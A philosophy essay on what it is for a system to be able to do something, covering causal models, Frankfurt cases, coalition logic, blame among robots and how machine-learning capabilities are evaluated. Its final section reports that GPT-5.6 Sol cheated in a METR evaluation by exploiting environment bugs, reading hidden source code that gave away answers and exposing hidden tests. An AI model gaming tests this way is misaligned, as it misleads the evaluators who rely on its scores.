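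Work on the meaning of "can" supports the idea that the relevant cause must be in the system. Santorio requires that the outcome depend on the subject, and *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* states this requirement in terms of causal sufficiency. The requirement rules out the technician's radio signal, because the signal is not a state of the robot. Nadathur (2022) also concludes that ability differs from pure possibility because its structure includes causal dependence. Her evidence comes from French, where one past-tense form of "can" normally implies that the person did the thing. But "Jean had the capacity to lift a fridge, but he didn't lift it" is acceptable in the same tense.

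An incompatibilist will not accept the test. The cautious mode was off because of a rounding step, and given that step and the schedule, it could not have been on. We could add the rounding to the model and change that too, but it also has causes, and tracing them back leads to the programmer and the manager who wrote the schedule, neither of whom is part of the robot. The test stops at states that the system ordinarily varies, and a compatibilist needs an argument for stopping there. One is that we try to influence these states when we train, warn or blame someone, but an incompatibilist can reply that this explains only why blame is useful.

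### The device that never fires

In Frankfurt's story, Jones kills the Mayor while a hidden device is ready to make him do it if he wavers. Let J be 1 if Jones decides on his own to kill the Mayor and 0 if he wavers. R is 1 if the device is armed, X is 1 if it fires, and K is 1 if Jones kills the Mayor.

- *X := 1 if R = 1 and J = 0, and 0 otherwise*
- *K := 1 if J = 1 or X = 1, and 0 otherwise*

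In the story, J and R are both 1, so X is 0 and K is 1. We can now compare three changes.

| Change | Does the device fire? | Does Jones kill the Mayor? |
|---|---|---|
| *do(R = 0)*: disarm the device | No | Yes |
| *do(J = 0)*: make Jones waver | Yes | Yes |
| *do(J = 0, X = 0)*: make him waver and keep the device idle | No | No |

Disarming the device does not change what Jones does. This supports the many readers who blame him, because the device played no part in the killing.

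If we make Jones waver, the Mayor still dies, because the device takes over. So if we count the device among Jones's circumstances, he lacked the specific ability to spare the Mayor that day. But if we make him waver and keep the device idle, as it actually was, the Mayor lives. This second intervention isolates the causal path from Jones's own decision to the killing. His capacity to hold back once he has decided to is intact, and the device would only have masked it.

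We can hold the device idle to learn about Jones's own capacity, but not to learn what would have happened to the Mayor, because the device would not have stayed idle. The method of holding a standby cause at its actual value comes from work on causation, where it shows that one rock broke a window even though a second thrower was ready to step in.

The device also shows that the boundary between a system and its circumstances need not be the surface of the body. The device is inside Jones's head, but we treat it as a circumstance because it carries out Black's plans and would override Jones's own decision. If we counted it as part of Jones, he would lack even the general ability to refrain from a killing that Black wants, and the case would look more like Larry's phobia.

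These calculations leave open whether Jones was able to waver. J is exogenous, so the model doesn't include the causes of his decision. Defenders of the traditional view of blame can say that he was able to waver, and that this alternative was enough. Their opponents can reply that a momentary hesitation, followed by the same murder, is too slight to explain why he is to blame. To decide whether he had even that alternative, we would have to add the causes of his decision to the model, and would then face the same question as with the cautious mode.

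### Where similarity gives a different answer

Interventions and Lewis's standards of similarity usually give the same results for counterfactuals. On both accounts, if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. Lewis needs a ranking of miracles to exclude the world where the signal fails, whereas an interventionist leaves the equation linking the button to the missiles in place.

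They disagree about some events that involve chance. In Gallow's example, someone offers you a bet on a coin toss whose result is not determined in advance. You refuse, and the coin lands heads, which would have won. It seems true that if you had taken the bet, you would have won. Let B be 1 if you take the bet and H be 1 if the coin lands heads, and let W be 0 if no money changes hands, 1 if you lose and 2 if you win. The equation is:

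*W := B + B × H*

Setting B to 1 and leaving H at its actual value of 1 gives W = 2, so you would have won.

Lewis's 1979 standards lead to a different answer. In the closest worlds where you take the bet, history matches ours until shortly before you accept. The toss is still to come, so the coin can land heads or tails without any miracle. A world where it lands heads resembles ours a little more, but only approximately, and Lewis gives approximate similarity little or no weight. You therefore lose in some of the closest worlds, so it is false that you would have won.

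McDonald (2022), in *Actual Causation*, explains why this seems wrong by changing the case. A man has bet heads and the coin has landed tails. If he had bet tails, he would have won. But if he had bet tails, snatched the coin out of the air and flipped it again, we cannot say that he would have won. We hold the result fixed when he changes only his bet, because betting doesn't affect the toss, but we let it vary when he also snatches the coin, because that does affect the toss.

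Similarly, suppose a leaking pipe above the aisle has an even chance of dripping oil in front of the robot just after the point where it should have braked, and that no oil fell that evening. If braking has no effect on the pipe, an interventionist assumes the floor would still have been dry and concludes that the robot would have stopped if it had braked. On Lewis's standards, oil might have fallen, so it is false that the robot would have stopped. The interventionist's answer is better for deciding whether the failure to brake caused us to lose the trolley that evening. But it depends on the luck that no oil fell, so anyone planning to run the robot in that aisle again should also account for the evenings when the pipe drips.

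A defender of similarity can get the natural answer about the coin by adding a rule that events causally independent of the supposed change stay as they are. McDonald notes that Jonathan Schaffer has proposed a version of this rule. But Lewis wanted counterfactuals to explain causation, and with this rule they no longer could.

Philosophers also disagree about whether interventions specify when the change occurs better than small miracles do. McDonald reports that Woodward thinks they do, partly because a miracle may come too early or too late, while Luke Glynn has argued that miracles work just as well. In the robot's case, *do(B = 1)* makes the change exactly at the braking, which avoids unwanted changes to the light.

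### Does the answer depend on the choice of variables?

Pearl presented his approach as an improvement on similarity because it replaces a vague comparison of whole worlds with a definite calculation. McDonald objects that the vagueness returns when we choose a model. The calculation needs an apt model, meaning one suitable for representing the situation, and she argues that "apt" is as hard to define as "similar".

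In one example, Suzy throws the only brick in reach at a window and breaks it. If she had not thrown it, Billy would have. A model with only two variables, Suzy's throw and the window, implies that the window would have survived if she had not thrown. A model that includes Billy implies that it would have broken anyway. If we leave Frankfurt's device out of the model of Jones, we make the same mistake and conclude that he was able to spare the Mayor.

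Requiring a model to include every relevant variable would be too vague, because "relevant" is no clearer than "similar". McDonald proposes a more exact rule, under which a model must include any variable that would depend on one variable in the model and affect another, if the first also affects the second by a separate route. Frankfurt's device is such a variable, because it depends on Jones's decision and affects the killing, which the decision also affects directly.

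Including too much in a causal model can be as misleading as leaving something out. McDonald adapts a case in which Alice and Betty vote independently for the same candidate, Alice on a green ballot and Betty on a red one. Suppose the model's variables are how Betty votes and whether she and Alice vote the same way. If we change Betty's vote while holding fixed that they vote the same way, Alice's vote changes too. The model then implies that if Betty had voted for the other candidate, that candidate would have received a green vote, which is absurd.

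We can produce the same error with the robot. Let M be the score minus the threshold, which was 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and let the robot brake if M is at least 0. This model matches what happened that evening. But if we treat M as exogenous and lower the threshold to 0.5, M is still −0.2, which implies that the score fell to 0.3 and the robot still does not brake. In reality, the score would have stayed at 0.6 and the robot would have braked.

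The usual remedy is to require that different variables stand for distinct things, so that any combination of their values is possible. M, S and T together fail this requirement, because the values of any two fix the third. But in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, McDonald shows that whether things count as distinct depends on what we allow to vary. Suppose a lever sends a train down the left or the right track, and both lead to the station. If there can be only one train, a train on the left track excludes a train on the right, and pulling the lever does not count as a cause of the train's arrival. If there could have been two trains, the tracks are distinct and pulling the lever does count. McDonald concludes that a model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities.

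Interventionists can accept much of this. Gallow describes a switch that sends steam to one of two vents, with a lid covering the right-hand vent. While the lid is there, the position of the switch determines whether the lid gets hot. If someone swings the lid over to the left-hand vent, the connection reverses. Gallow argues that a model that leaves out the lid's position is correct as long as the lid stays on the right, though a critic may call it wrong because of that omission. Similarly, we can correctly say, without mentioning oxygen, that striking a match determines whether it lights. A model of the robot that leaves out the floor is also correct, as long as it is used only on dry evenings and not on oily ones.

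They can also point out that we can test many models. If someone claims that the score falls whenever we lower the threshold, we can put the robot back in the dim aisle, lower the threshold and read the log. We have no comparable way to measure how similar two possible worlds are. Woodward himself defends rules of thumb for choosing variables but accepts that they usually won't pick out one best set.

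This reply is convincing about causation but less so about ability. Once we agree on the equations, we can test what happens when we change the light or the threshold, but we can't determine by experiment whether to treat the threshold as part of the robot or as one of the conditions it works under. If the manufacturer sells the detector with a fixed threshold, we have reason to count the threshold as part of the robot. If warehouse staff adjust it with a dial every morning, it looks more like the lighting, and a robot that would have stopped at a setting of 0.5 may have been able to stop, even though the setting was badly chosen that day.

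## Is a system able to do something it does not know how to do?

If warehouse staff adjust the robot's threshold with a dial, they could have prevented the collision by turning it to 0.5. But they may have had no way of telling which setting would work in the light that evening.

Suppose a robot with a working arm stands in front of a safe whose three-digit code is 407. The robot can press any keys, so it can press 4, 0 and 7, and if it did, the safe would open. But nobody has told it the code. If we ask it to open the safe, it can only guess, with a one in a thousand chance of being right.

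Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Without Action Types*, would say that the robot has the causal ability to open the safe, because one of its available actions guarantees that result. It lacks the epistemic ability, which also requires knowing which action that is. Their own example, which closely resembles Kenny's, is someone who could pick the queen of diamonds from a face-down pack but doesn't know which card it is.

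Which kind of ability matters depends on why we are asking. An engineer checking that the arm can work the keypad needs to know only about causal ability, but someone who wants what is in the safe needs a robot with epistemic ability.

### Knowing that and knowing which

In lecture slides on the logic of systems with several agents, Goranko (2024) separates three claims that are easy to run together. For the safe, they are:

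1. The robot has a way to open the safe.
2. The robot knows that it has a way to open the safe.
3. There is a way to open the safe that the robot knows will work.

Goranko says that only the third claim implies practical ability. If the robot knows that the code has three digits and that the keypad works, the first two claims are true, because for every code that might be right, there is a sequence of keys that opens the safe. The third is false if the robot gets only one attempt, because no single sequence works for every code that might be right.

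The third claim does not require the robot to know the code. If the safe allows unlimited attempts, the robot can start at 000 and work upwards. At five seconds an attempt, it will open the safe within about 83 minutes. It therefore knows how to open the safe within an hour and a half, but not within the next minute. If the safe locks permanently after three wrong codes, the robot doesn't know how to open it at all.

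Logicians usually say that an agent knows something if it is true in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. For a robot, we can take these to be the situations in which its sensors and memory would be in the same state, so we do not have to decide whether it has beliefs. This standard is generous, because a robot would count as knowing the code even if the code were stored in a file that its program never opens.

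### Betting on a hidden coin

*Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) aims to define the epistemic sense of ability exactly. It uses "stit" logic, short for "seeing to it that", in which an agent sees to it that something is true if its action guarantees it.

Duijf and colleagues describe two games in which one player puts a coin on the table and another bets on which side is up. The bettor can see the coin in the first game but not in the second. In each game, one of her two possible bets would win, so she always has the causal ability to win, but she has the epistemic ability only when she can see the coin.

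Horty and Pacuit reject two simple definitions because neither tells the games apart:

- **She knows that it is possible for her to see to it that she wins.** This is true in both games, because even when she can't see the coin, she knows that one of the bets is a winner.
- **It is possible that she knows she is seeing to it that she wins.** This is false in both games, because in Horty and Pacuit's models nobody knows which action they are performing at the moment they perform it.

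One solution is to group actions into types. Betting heads when the coin shows heads and betting heads when it shows tails are different actions with different results, but they are the same type of action. On this definition, the bettor is able to win if there is a type of action available to her that she knows guarantees a win. If she can see that the coin shows heads, "bet heads" is such a type, but if she can't see the coin, there is no such type.

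Duijf and colleagues reply that the second simple definition was right. If we allow that people can know what they are doing, a bettor who sees heads and bets heads knows that she is winning, while one who can't see the coin does not. They prove that we can convert any model with action types into one without them and keep the same results about what the agent knowingly does. But their conversion uses the types to work out what the agent knows about her own action, so whoever builds the original model still has to decide which actions are of the same type.

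What counts as a type of action matters in the safe example. "Press the right code" describes something the robot could do whatever the code is, and the robot knows that doing it would open the safe. If this counted as a type of action, the robot would have the epistemic ability after all. To avoid this, we must count "press 4, 0, 7" as a type but not "press the right code". Horty and Pacuit suggest that types of action are what an agent controls most directly, which gives the right answer here. But their definition then takes for granted what the agent controls, much as the conditional accounts took basic actions for granted.

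### Whatever the others do

The unknown fact may also be what somebody else is about to do. In game theory, a group has the strategic ability to ensure a result if its members have a joint choice that brings it about whatever everyone else does. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, gives a definition that amounts to this:

*Group C can ensure X if and only if C has a joint choice s such that, for every choice t that the others could make, s and t together lead to X.*

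This has the same order as Goranko's third claim. The group must have one choice that works against everything the others might do, not just a good reply to each of their choices.

*A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly 2002) builds coalition logic on this idea, writing [C]φ for "the group C can ensure that φ is true". One of its principles is that if one group can ensure φ and another group with no members in common can ensure ψ, then together they can ensure both.

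This principle assumes that the groups do not interfere with each other. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies this as one of three assumptions built into Pauly's logic and constructs a logic without them. The other two are that every group always has a joint action available and that only one outcome is possible once everyone has acted.

*Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (Troquard, 2021) gives an example of how the first assumption can fail. A client wants two original copies of *Robinson Crusoe*, and three online sellers each list one. The second seller has no stock and buys its books from the third. If both listings depend on the same copy, the second and third sellers are each able to supply a book, but together they are not able to supply two.

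Coalition logic describes a single round of choices. In *Alternating-time temporal logic* (2002), Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman deal with strategies that unfold over time, using a logic they first proposed in 1997, before Pauly's work. Older logics of time could describe what happens in every possible future or in at least one. Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, can also describe what happens in every future that remains possible when a group follows a particular strategy. For example, we can use it to say that a robot has a strategy for eventually opening the safe, whatever anyone else does.

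However, *Constructive Knowledge* (Jamroga and Ågotnes, 2007) points out that ATL applies only to agents with perfect information about the current state of the world, and that such agents are rare. ATL counts "press 407 if the code is 407, and 512 if the code is 512" as a strategy, although a robot that does not know the code can't follow it.

Adding a way to express knowledge did not solve the problem at first. In *Knowing How to Play*, Herzig and Troquard (2006) trace odd results in an early version of this approach to the strategies that agents follow in situations they can't tell apart. The usual remedy is to allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same act in all such situations.

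Uniform strategies also help explain what the delivery robot needed to know. Suppose that trolleys and harmless shadows both score 0.6 in dim light. "Brake for trolleys and drive through shadows" is then not a uniform strategy, but "brake at 0.6" is, and it would have prevented the collision. The robot didn't need to know that a trolley was in front of it to stop safely, only to avoid hitting trolleys without also stopping for shadows.

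### Two robots in a corridor

Robots A and B enter a corridor from opposite ends. Each must commit to the left or the right side, as marked on the floor plan, before it can see the other's choice. They are safe only if they take different sides.

| | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes left** | Collision | Safe |
| **A goes right** | Safe | Collision |

A has a safe reply to each of B's moves, because it can always take the other side. But neither of A's moves is safe against both of B's, so A can't ensure safety alone. The same is true of B. Together they can ensure it by having one go left and the other right.

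Neither robot can ensure a collision either. Pauly uses a two-by-two game to make the general point that when one player can't ensure a result, the other can't necessarily prevent it.

If A chose first and B could see its choice, B alone could ensure safety by taking the other side. Each robot lacks information about the other's choice. Pauly treats simultaneous moves as a source of imperfect information. From A's point of view, B's choice is like the unknown code of the safe.

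Suppose both robots go left and collide. In causal terms, A could have avoided the collision. B's choice was part of A's circumstances, and A often varies which side it takes. If we hold B's choice fixed and change A's to "right", the robots pass safely. A therefore passes the earlier test for a specific ability, even though coalition logic implies that it could not ensure safety. These results are compatible because A had a move that would have worked but no way of knowing which move it was.

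Coalition logic also ignores chance. If A picks its side by tossing a fair coin, it has a 50% chance of being safe whatever B does. That may be worth knowing, but it does not guarantee that A will be safe.

Now suppose each robot can also stop in a bay at its own end of the corridor, out of the other's way.

| | B goes left | B goes right | B stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A goes left** | Collision | Safe | Safe |
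| **A goes right** | Safe | Collision | Safe |
| **A stops** | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Every outcome in the bottom row is safe, so A can now ensure safety by stopping, without knowing anything about B's plans. B can do the same. The pair can ensure safe passage through the corridor, but neither robot can do so alone, because stopping leaves it where it started and each of its other moves might end in a collision.

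The result depends on the bays. If A could stop only on the left side of the corridor, stopping would be as dangerous as going left.

### Who could have prevented it?

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, use strategic ability to define blame. In their definition, a "play" consists of everyone's choices and the resulting outcome:

*Group C is blamable for φ in a play if and only if φ is true in that play and C had a joint choice that would have made φ false whatever the others did.*

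Suppose again that both robots go left and collide. Without the bays, neither robot is blamable, because neither had a move that was sure to prevent the collision, but the pair is blamable, because the robots could have taken different sides. With the bays, each robot is blamable as well, because it could have stopped.

It can make sense to blame a pair when neither member is to blame. The problem without the bays is that the robots had no way to coordinate. An engineer could fix this by programming every robot to keep to its own right, so that two robots facing each other would take opposite sides. This repair concerns the pair, and there is no reason to make it to one robot and not the other.

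Naumov and Tao contrast their definition with earlier ones, including one that Ming Xu proposed and Broersen, Herzig and Troquard extended to groups. Under that definition, agents are responsible only if their actions made the outcome unavoidable. This excludes many cases of negligence. If a gun owner leaves a loaded gun where a child can reach it, the child may never touch it, so leaving it there does not make a death unavoidable. But if a death occurs, the owner could have prevented it by locking the gun away, and is therefore blamable under Naumov and Tao's definition.

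Emiliano Lorini and François Schwarzentruber instead say that the outcome depends on the group if everyone else together could not have forced it. The three definitions give different results for the corridor.

| What the definition requires, besides the collision | Who meets it without the bays? | Who meets it with the bays? |
|---|---|---|
| They could have ensured safety | Only the pair | Each robot, and the pair |
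| Their actions made the collision unavoidable | Only the pair | Only the pair |
| The others could not have forced the collision | Each robot, and the pair | Each robot, and the pair |

Only the first definition gives different answers for the two corridors, so it is the one to use for deciding whether installing the bays gave each robot the power to keep itself safe.

But it is too harsh as an account of blame. Suppose the robots had agreed that A would go left and B would go right, and B then went left. A kept to the agreement, but it is as blamable as B because it too could have stopped. This follows from one of Naumov and Tao's axioms, Fairness, which implies that a group that is blamable for a collision in one play of the game is blamable in every play that ends in a collision, regardless of who did what.

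The definition also implies that if A is blamable, so is any group that includes A, even if the other members are bystanders, such as the night cleaner. In a later paper, Naumov and Tao defend this as ordinary usage, since a headline that blames millennials for the decline of American cheese doesn't imply that no millennial likes it. We could avoid the result by blaming only the smallest groups that could have prevented the harm.

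*The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2019) adds degrees of blame, which it measures by the cost of preventing the outcome. This distinguishes a robot that could have prevented the collision by waiting five seconds from one that would have had to drop its load. The measure still does not distinguish A from B when B breaks the agreement, because the cost of stopping would have been the same for both.

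### Those who could not have known

The most serious objection is that an agent can be blamable under the definition even if it had no way of knowing what to do. Suppose the safe contains the only fire extinguisher in the warehouse, and the robot gets one attempt at the code while a fire spreads. It guesses wrong, and the warehouse burns down. Pressing 4, 0 and 7 would have saved the building, so the robot counts as blamable.

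Naumov and Tao (2018) raise this objection to their own definition in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, using the example of a traffic accident. A self-driving truck's brakes fail as it approaches a junction. The driver of a car sees the truck's flashing lights and realises she must either slow down or speed up, but she doesn't know how fast the truck is going. Slowing down will prevent a collision if the truck is going fast, and speeding up will prevent one if it is going slowly. The truck is going slowly, but she slows down, and they collide. She had a strategy that would have prevented the collision, but Naumov and Tao think a court would be unlikely to hold her responsible.

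They therefore add a knowledge condition. A group is blamable for an outcome if the outcome happened and the group had a joint choice that would have prevented it in every starting situation the group could not tell apart from the actual one. The driver had no such choice, because she could not tell a slow truck from a fast one. A self-driving car that received the truck's speed by radio would have known to speed up, and would be blamable for slowing down.

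The robot that guessed the wrong code is no longer blamable either. But the robots in the corridor with the bays still are, since each could know that stopping was safe without knowing what the other would do. The new condition also doesn't excuse people who don't know what harm they have caused. For example, a murderer is to blame for a death even if he never finds out that the victim died.

The condition may excuse too much, because it requires certainty. Suppose the driver is almost sure the truck is going slowly but can't rule out that it is going fast. Speeding up is clearly the better choice, but she doesn't know it will work. If she slows down and hits the truck, she is not to blame under this condition, even though she took a risk she had good reason to avoid.

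The definition also takes into account only what agents know just before they act. Suppose the driver had a radio that would have told her the truck's speed, and she had switched it off that morning because the messages annoyed her. Under the definition, she is not to blame, because she didn't know the speed when she reached the junction. To blame her, we have to start the game earlier and count switching off the radio as one of her moves. In that longer game, she had a strategy she could have known would work, which was to leave the radio on and do whatever suited the speed it reported.

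### What a group knows

The original objection also applies to groups, because their members may know different things. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, a group has distributed knowledge, which is everything its members could work out if they pooled their information. Their earlier work on what groups know how to do, *Together We Know How to Achieve* (2017), also uses distributed knowledge.

Suppose three robots stand at the safe, and each must press one key in turn. The first knows that its digit is 4, the second that its digit is 0 and the third that its digit is 7. None knows the whole code, but if each presses the digit it knows, the safe opens. *Representing Strategies* (2016) points out that a uniform strategy for a group requires only that each member knows its own part, so nobody has to know the whole plan.

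Now suppose the first robot knows only the second's digit, and the second knows only the first's. Together, the three robots have the same information as before, so they still have distributed knowledge of the code. But unless they can communicate, the first two can only guess which key to press. Naumov and Tao's definition treats the two cases alike. Under this definition, if the robots have no radio and the warehouse burns down, the group is to blame for not using information that its members had no way to share.

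## When does a machine-learning model count as able to do a task?

If the robot at the safe happened to guess 407, the door would open, but nobody would conclude that the robot knows how to open safes. People who test language models likewise have to avoid concluding from a lucky answer that a model has an ability, or from a wrong answer that it lacks one. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program that continues a piece of text. Its developers use an automatic procedure to adjust billions of numbers until the program continues its training texts well, rather than writing rules for it as an engineer wrote the robot's braking rule. As a result, nobody can tell what the model is able to do just by reading the program.

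Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis of ability to machine-learning models. "Capability" is the usual word in machine learning for a general ability, such as adding two-digit numbers. Their account does not depend on whether models are agents.

### Where the model ends

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its core is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary. Other software has to split the user's text into tokens, turn the scores into probabilities, pick the next token, add it to the list and run the function again. A commercial chatbot may also have hidden instructions at the start of each conversation and filters that block some requests and replies.

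Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model. They treat everything else, including the prompt, as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where we test whether someone can tell Ming vases from forgeries. To test whether a model can add 23 and 34, we can ask "What is 23 + 34?" on its own or put ten solved sums before the question. Both prompts contain the same sum, but the model may do much better with one than with the other.

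They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. As a rule of thumb, they count a feature as part of the model to the extent that testers hold it fixed in every evaluation. Researchers often vary how they split the text or pick the next token, so these procedures fall outside the model.

Whether a system is able to do a task can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. Suppose a perfect filter blocks every reply that contains instructions for making a bomb. The chatbot as a whole cannot give such instructions, but the model inside it may still be able to. Harding and Sharadin say that the filter masks the model's general ability, as bubble wrap masks an owner's ability to break a vase. The model lacks the more specific ability to give the instructions in that product.

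Testers also have to specify what counts as doing the task. For addition, they can use pairs of numbers and accept only the correct sum. For judging whether film reviews are positive, they have to choose which reviews to use, and reviews of war films may give misleading results if users will mostly submit reviews of romantic comedies. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Harding and Sharadin argue that no benchmark can define an ability, because its questions always differ somewhat from what people want the model to do, and because most abilities have no benchmark.

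### Reliability and performance

The crudest test is to ask a model one question under one set of conditions and see whether the answer is right. Harding and Sharadin show why this is not enough by imagining a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each token has a one in 50,000 chance of coming next. UNIFORM could therefore produce any answer that a real language model gives, but it is not able to add, translate or do much else. So an account of ability must require **reliability**, meaning success across a range of suitable questions.

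Some recent technical papers define capability in a way that requires more than a single success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the probability of success exceeds a threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. A single failure is also weak evidence about capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a wrong answer may come from ambiguous wording or from a scoring program that misread the output, and defines capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar questions.

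Repeating the questions does not help if the conditions are bad throughout. Kevin may misjudge fifty vases in a row because the room is dark, but he is still an expert. Harding and Sharadin therefore also require an account to **distinguish ability from performance**. This distinction matters for language models because their performance varies so much with the background conditions. Solved examples in the prompt, or an instruction to reason step by step, often improve their answers. On one set of abstract puzzles, researchers got much better results just by changing how they split the input into tokens.

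These two requirements suggest a definition that Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners assume:

*A model is able to φ if and only if there are some background conditions in which it reliably φs.*

This is a version of the possibility account. The model may succeed only in conditions that no one has tested, so repeated failures do not refute the claim that it is able to do the task.

Not every practitioner defines ability this way. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages performance over a range of prompts and requires the result to hold when the wording changes slightly. A model that succeeds with only one prompt in fifty would probably fail this standard. But the paper also calls a capability "latent" if prompting can bring it out, and "absent" only if the model would need further training, which is close to the definition Harding and Sharadin describe.

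### Right answers by coincidence

They object to that definition because a model may reliably give right answers without having the ability. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but this is no evidence that it can add. The same is true if the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to output 57.

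An account must therefore give **no credit for coincidence**. Kevin might label every vase correctly because he has memorised the labels. Or he might be sorting the vases by condition, in a collection where the shabby ones happen to be the forgeries. In both cases he is reliable on these vases but may do badly on the next collection.

Researchers have found the same faults in real models. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but McCoy and colleagues found that simple shortcuts explained much of its success. One was to assume that a conclusion follows if it repeats enough of the premise's words. This shortcut fails on "The manager who hired the driver resigned", which does not imply that the driver resigned. BERT did worse on examples the researchers wrote to make such shortcuts fail. Kıcıman and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4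 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

UNIFORM is also a problem for the practitioners' definition. Harding and Sharadin count the procedure for picking tokens, including its random numbers, among the background conditions. If we may choose any background conditions, we can choose random numbers that make UNIFORM answer every question in a test correctly.

### Adding the attempt

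Harding and Sharadin's solution is to put an "if" back into the definition:

*A model is able to φ if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following reliably holds: if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at φ-ing, then the model succeeds in φ-ing.*

For short, they say that the model "tries" to φ when its output has this kind of explanation. They do not mean that it has a will or feels effort. A model is trying to add, for example, if we can predict its output better by assuming this than by assuming an alternative, such as that it is repeating a number or picking one at random.

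A good explanation also tells us what would have happened if things had been different, so we can test it by changing the input. Harding and Sharadin propose that an output is directed at a task if it meets two conditions:

- **Sensitivity:** the output changes when we change the parts of the input that matter to the task.
- **Insensitivity:** the output stays the same when we change only parts that do not matter to the task.

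For the sum, we can change 23 to 24, which matters, or replace "+" with "plus", which doesn't.

| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Replace "+" with "plus" | Is it trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | Output changes to 58 | Output stays at 57 | Yes |
| Output 57 whatever the question | Output stays at 57 | Output stays at 57 | No |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | Output probably changes | Output probably changes | No |

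We can also check what the model is doing instead of the task. If we change the instruction from "output 57" to "output 61" and the model outputs 61, the best explanation is that it is repeating the number it was given.

A model can be trying to do a task even if its output is wrong. If it answers 56 to "What is 23 + 34?" however we word the question, and 57 when we change 23 to 24, it is trying to add and making a mistake.

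### The protocol

The test leads to a procedure for evaluating models:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and write many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts.
3. Put every question to the model in each set of conditions.
4. Test whether each output was an attempt at the task, using a test chosen in advance, and throw away the outputs that were not.
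5. Conclude that the model has the ability if, in at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions where it tried.

Suppose we give a model 200 sums with a plain prompt. Ninety outputs pass the test of trying, and 81 of those are right. The other 110 fail it and are all wrong, perhaps because the model only repeated the question.

| | Attempts | Other outputs | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
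| Right | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| Wrong | 9 | 110 | 119 |
| Share right | 90% | 0% | 40.5% |

An ordinary benchmark would give the model a score of 40.5%. The protocol gives it 90%, because it does not count a repeated question as a failed attempt to add. If reliability requires at least 80%, the model counts as able to add under the protocol but not by its raw score.

The 90% success rate may still be misleading if the 90 attempts are unusual. If they are all easy sums with no carrying, they are little evidence of how the model would do on harder ones. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming an ability when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. We can look for a prompt that leads it to attempt more. If ten solved examples raise the number of attempts to 190, and 171 of those are right, the success rate is still 90%, but it now covers nearly all the sums.

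They use the same distinction to explain why different prompts help. Solved examples show the model which task to attempt, so it attempts the task more often. An instruction to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. With that instruction, the model might still make 90 attempts but get 88 right instead of 81.

Giving every model the same prompt can make a comparison unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another, just as a dim room handicaps a person with poor eyesight more than a rival who sees well. Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing each model under the conditions in which it does best. But to find out how well the models will work in a particular product, we should vary only what its users can change, which is usually the prompt.

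### GPT-5.6 Sol

A test in June 2026 shows how much can depend on how evaluators treat outputs that are not attempts at the task. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes.

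To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*. We can write the curve as

*p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)*

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. If *b* is 1, the model has a one in three chance on tasks twice as long.

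A model's time horizon summarises many abilities and does not show which ones the model has, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

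GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as improving its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model found hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. It calculated the horizon in three ways.

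| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The three treatments give very different results, and the scores don't show which is right. The test also has too few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable and that only five of its 228 tasks are that long. Even the interval around 11.3 hours extends well past that limit, and the interval obtained by discarding the cheating runs has an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

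Too few hard tasks can make a measurement uncertain even when cheating is not the main problem. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not put a tight upper limit on the model's ability. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

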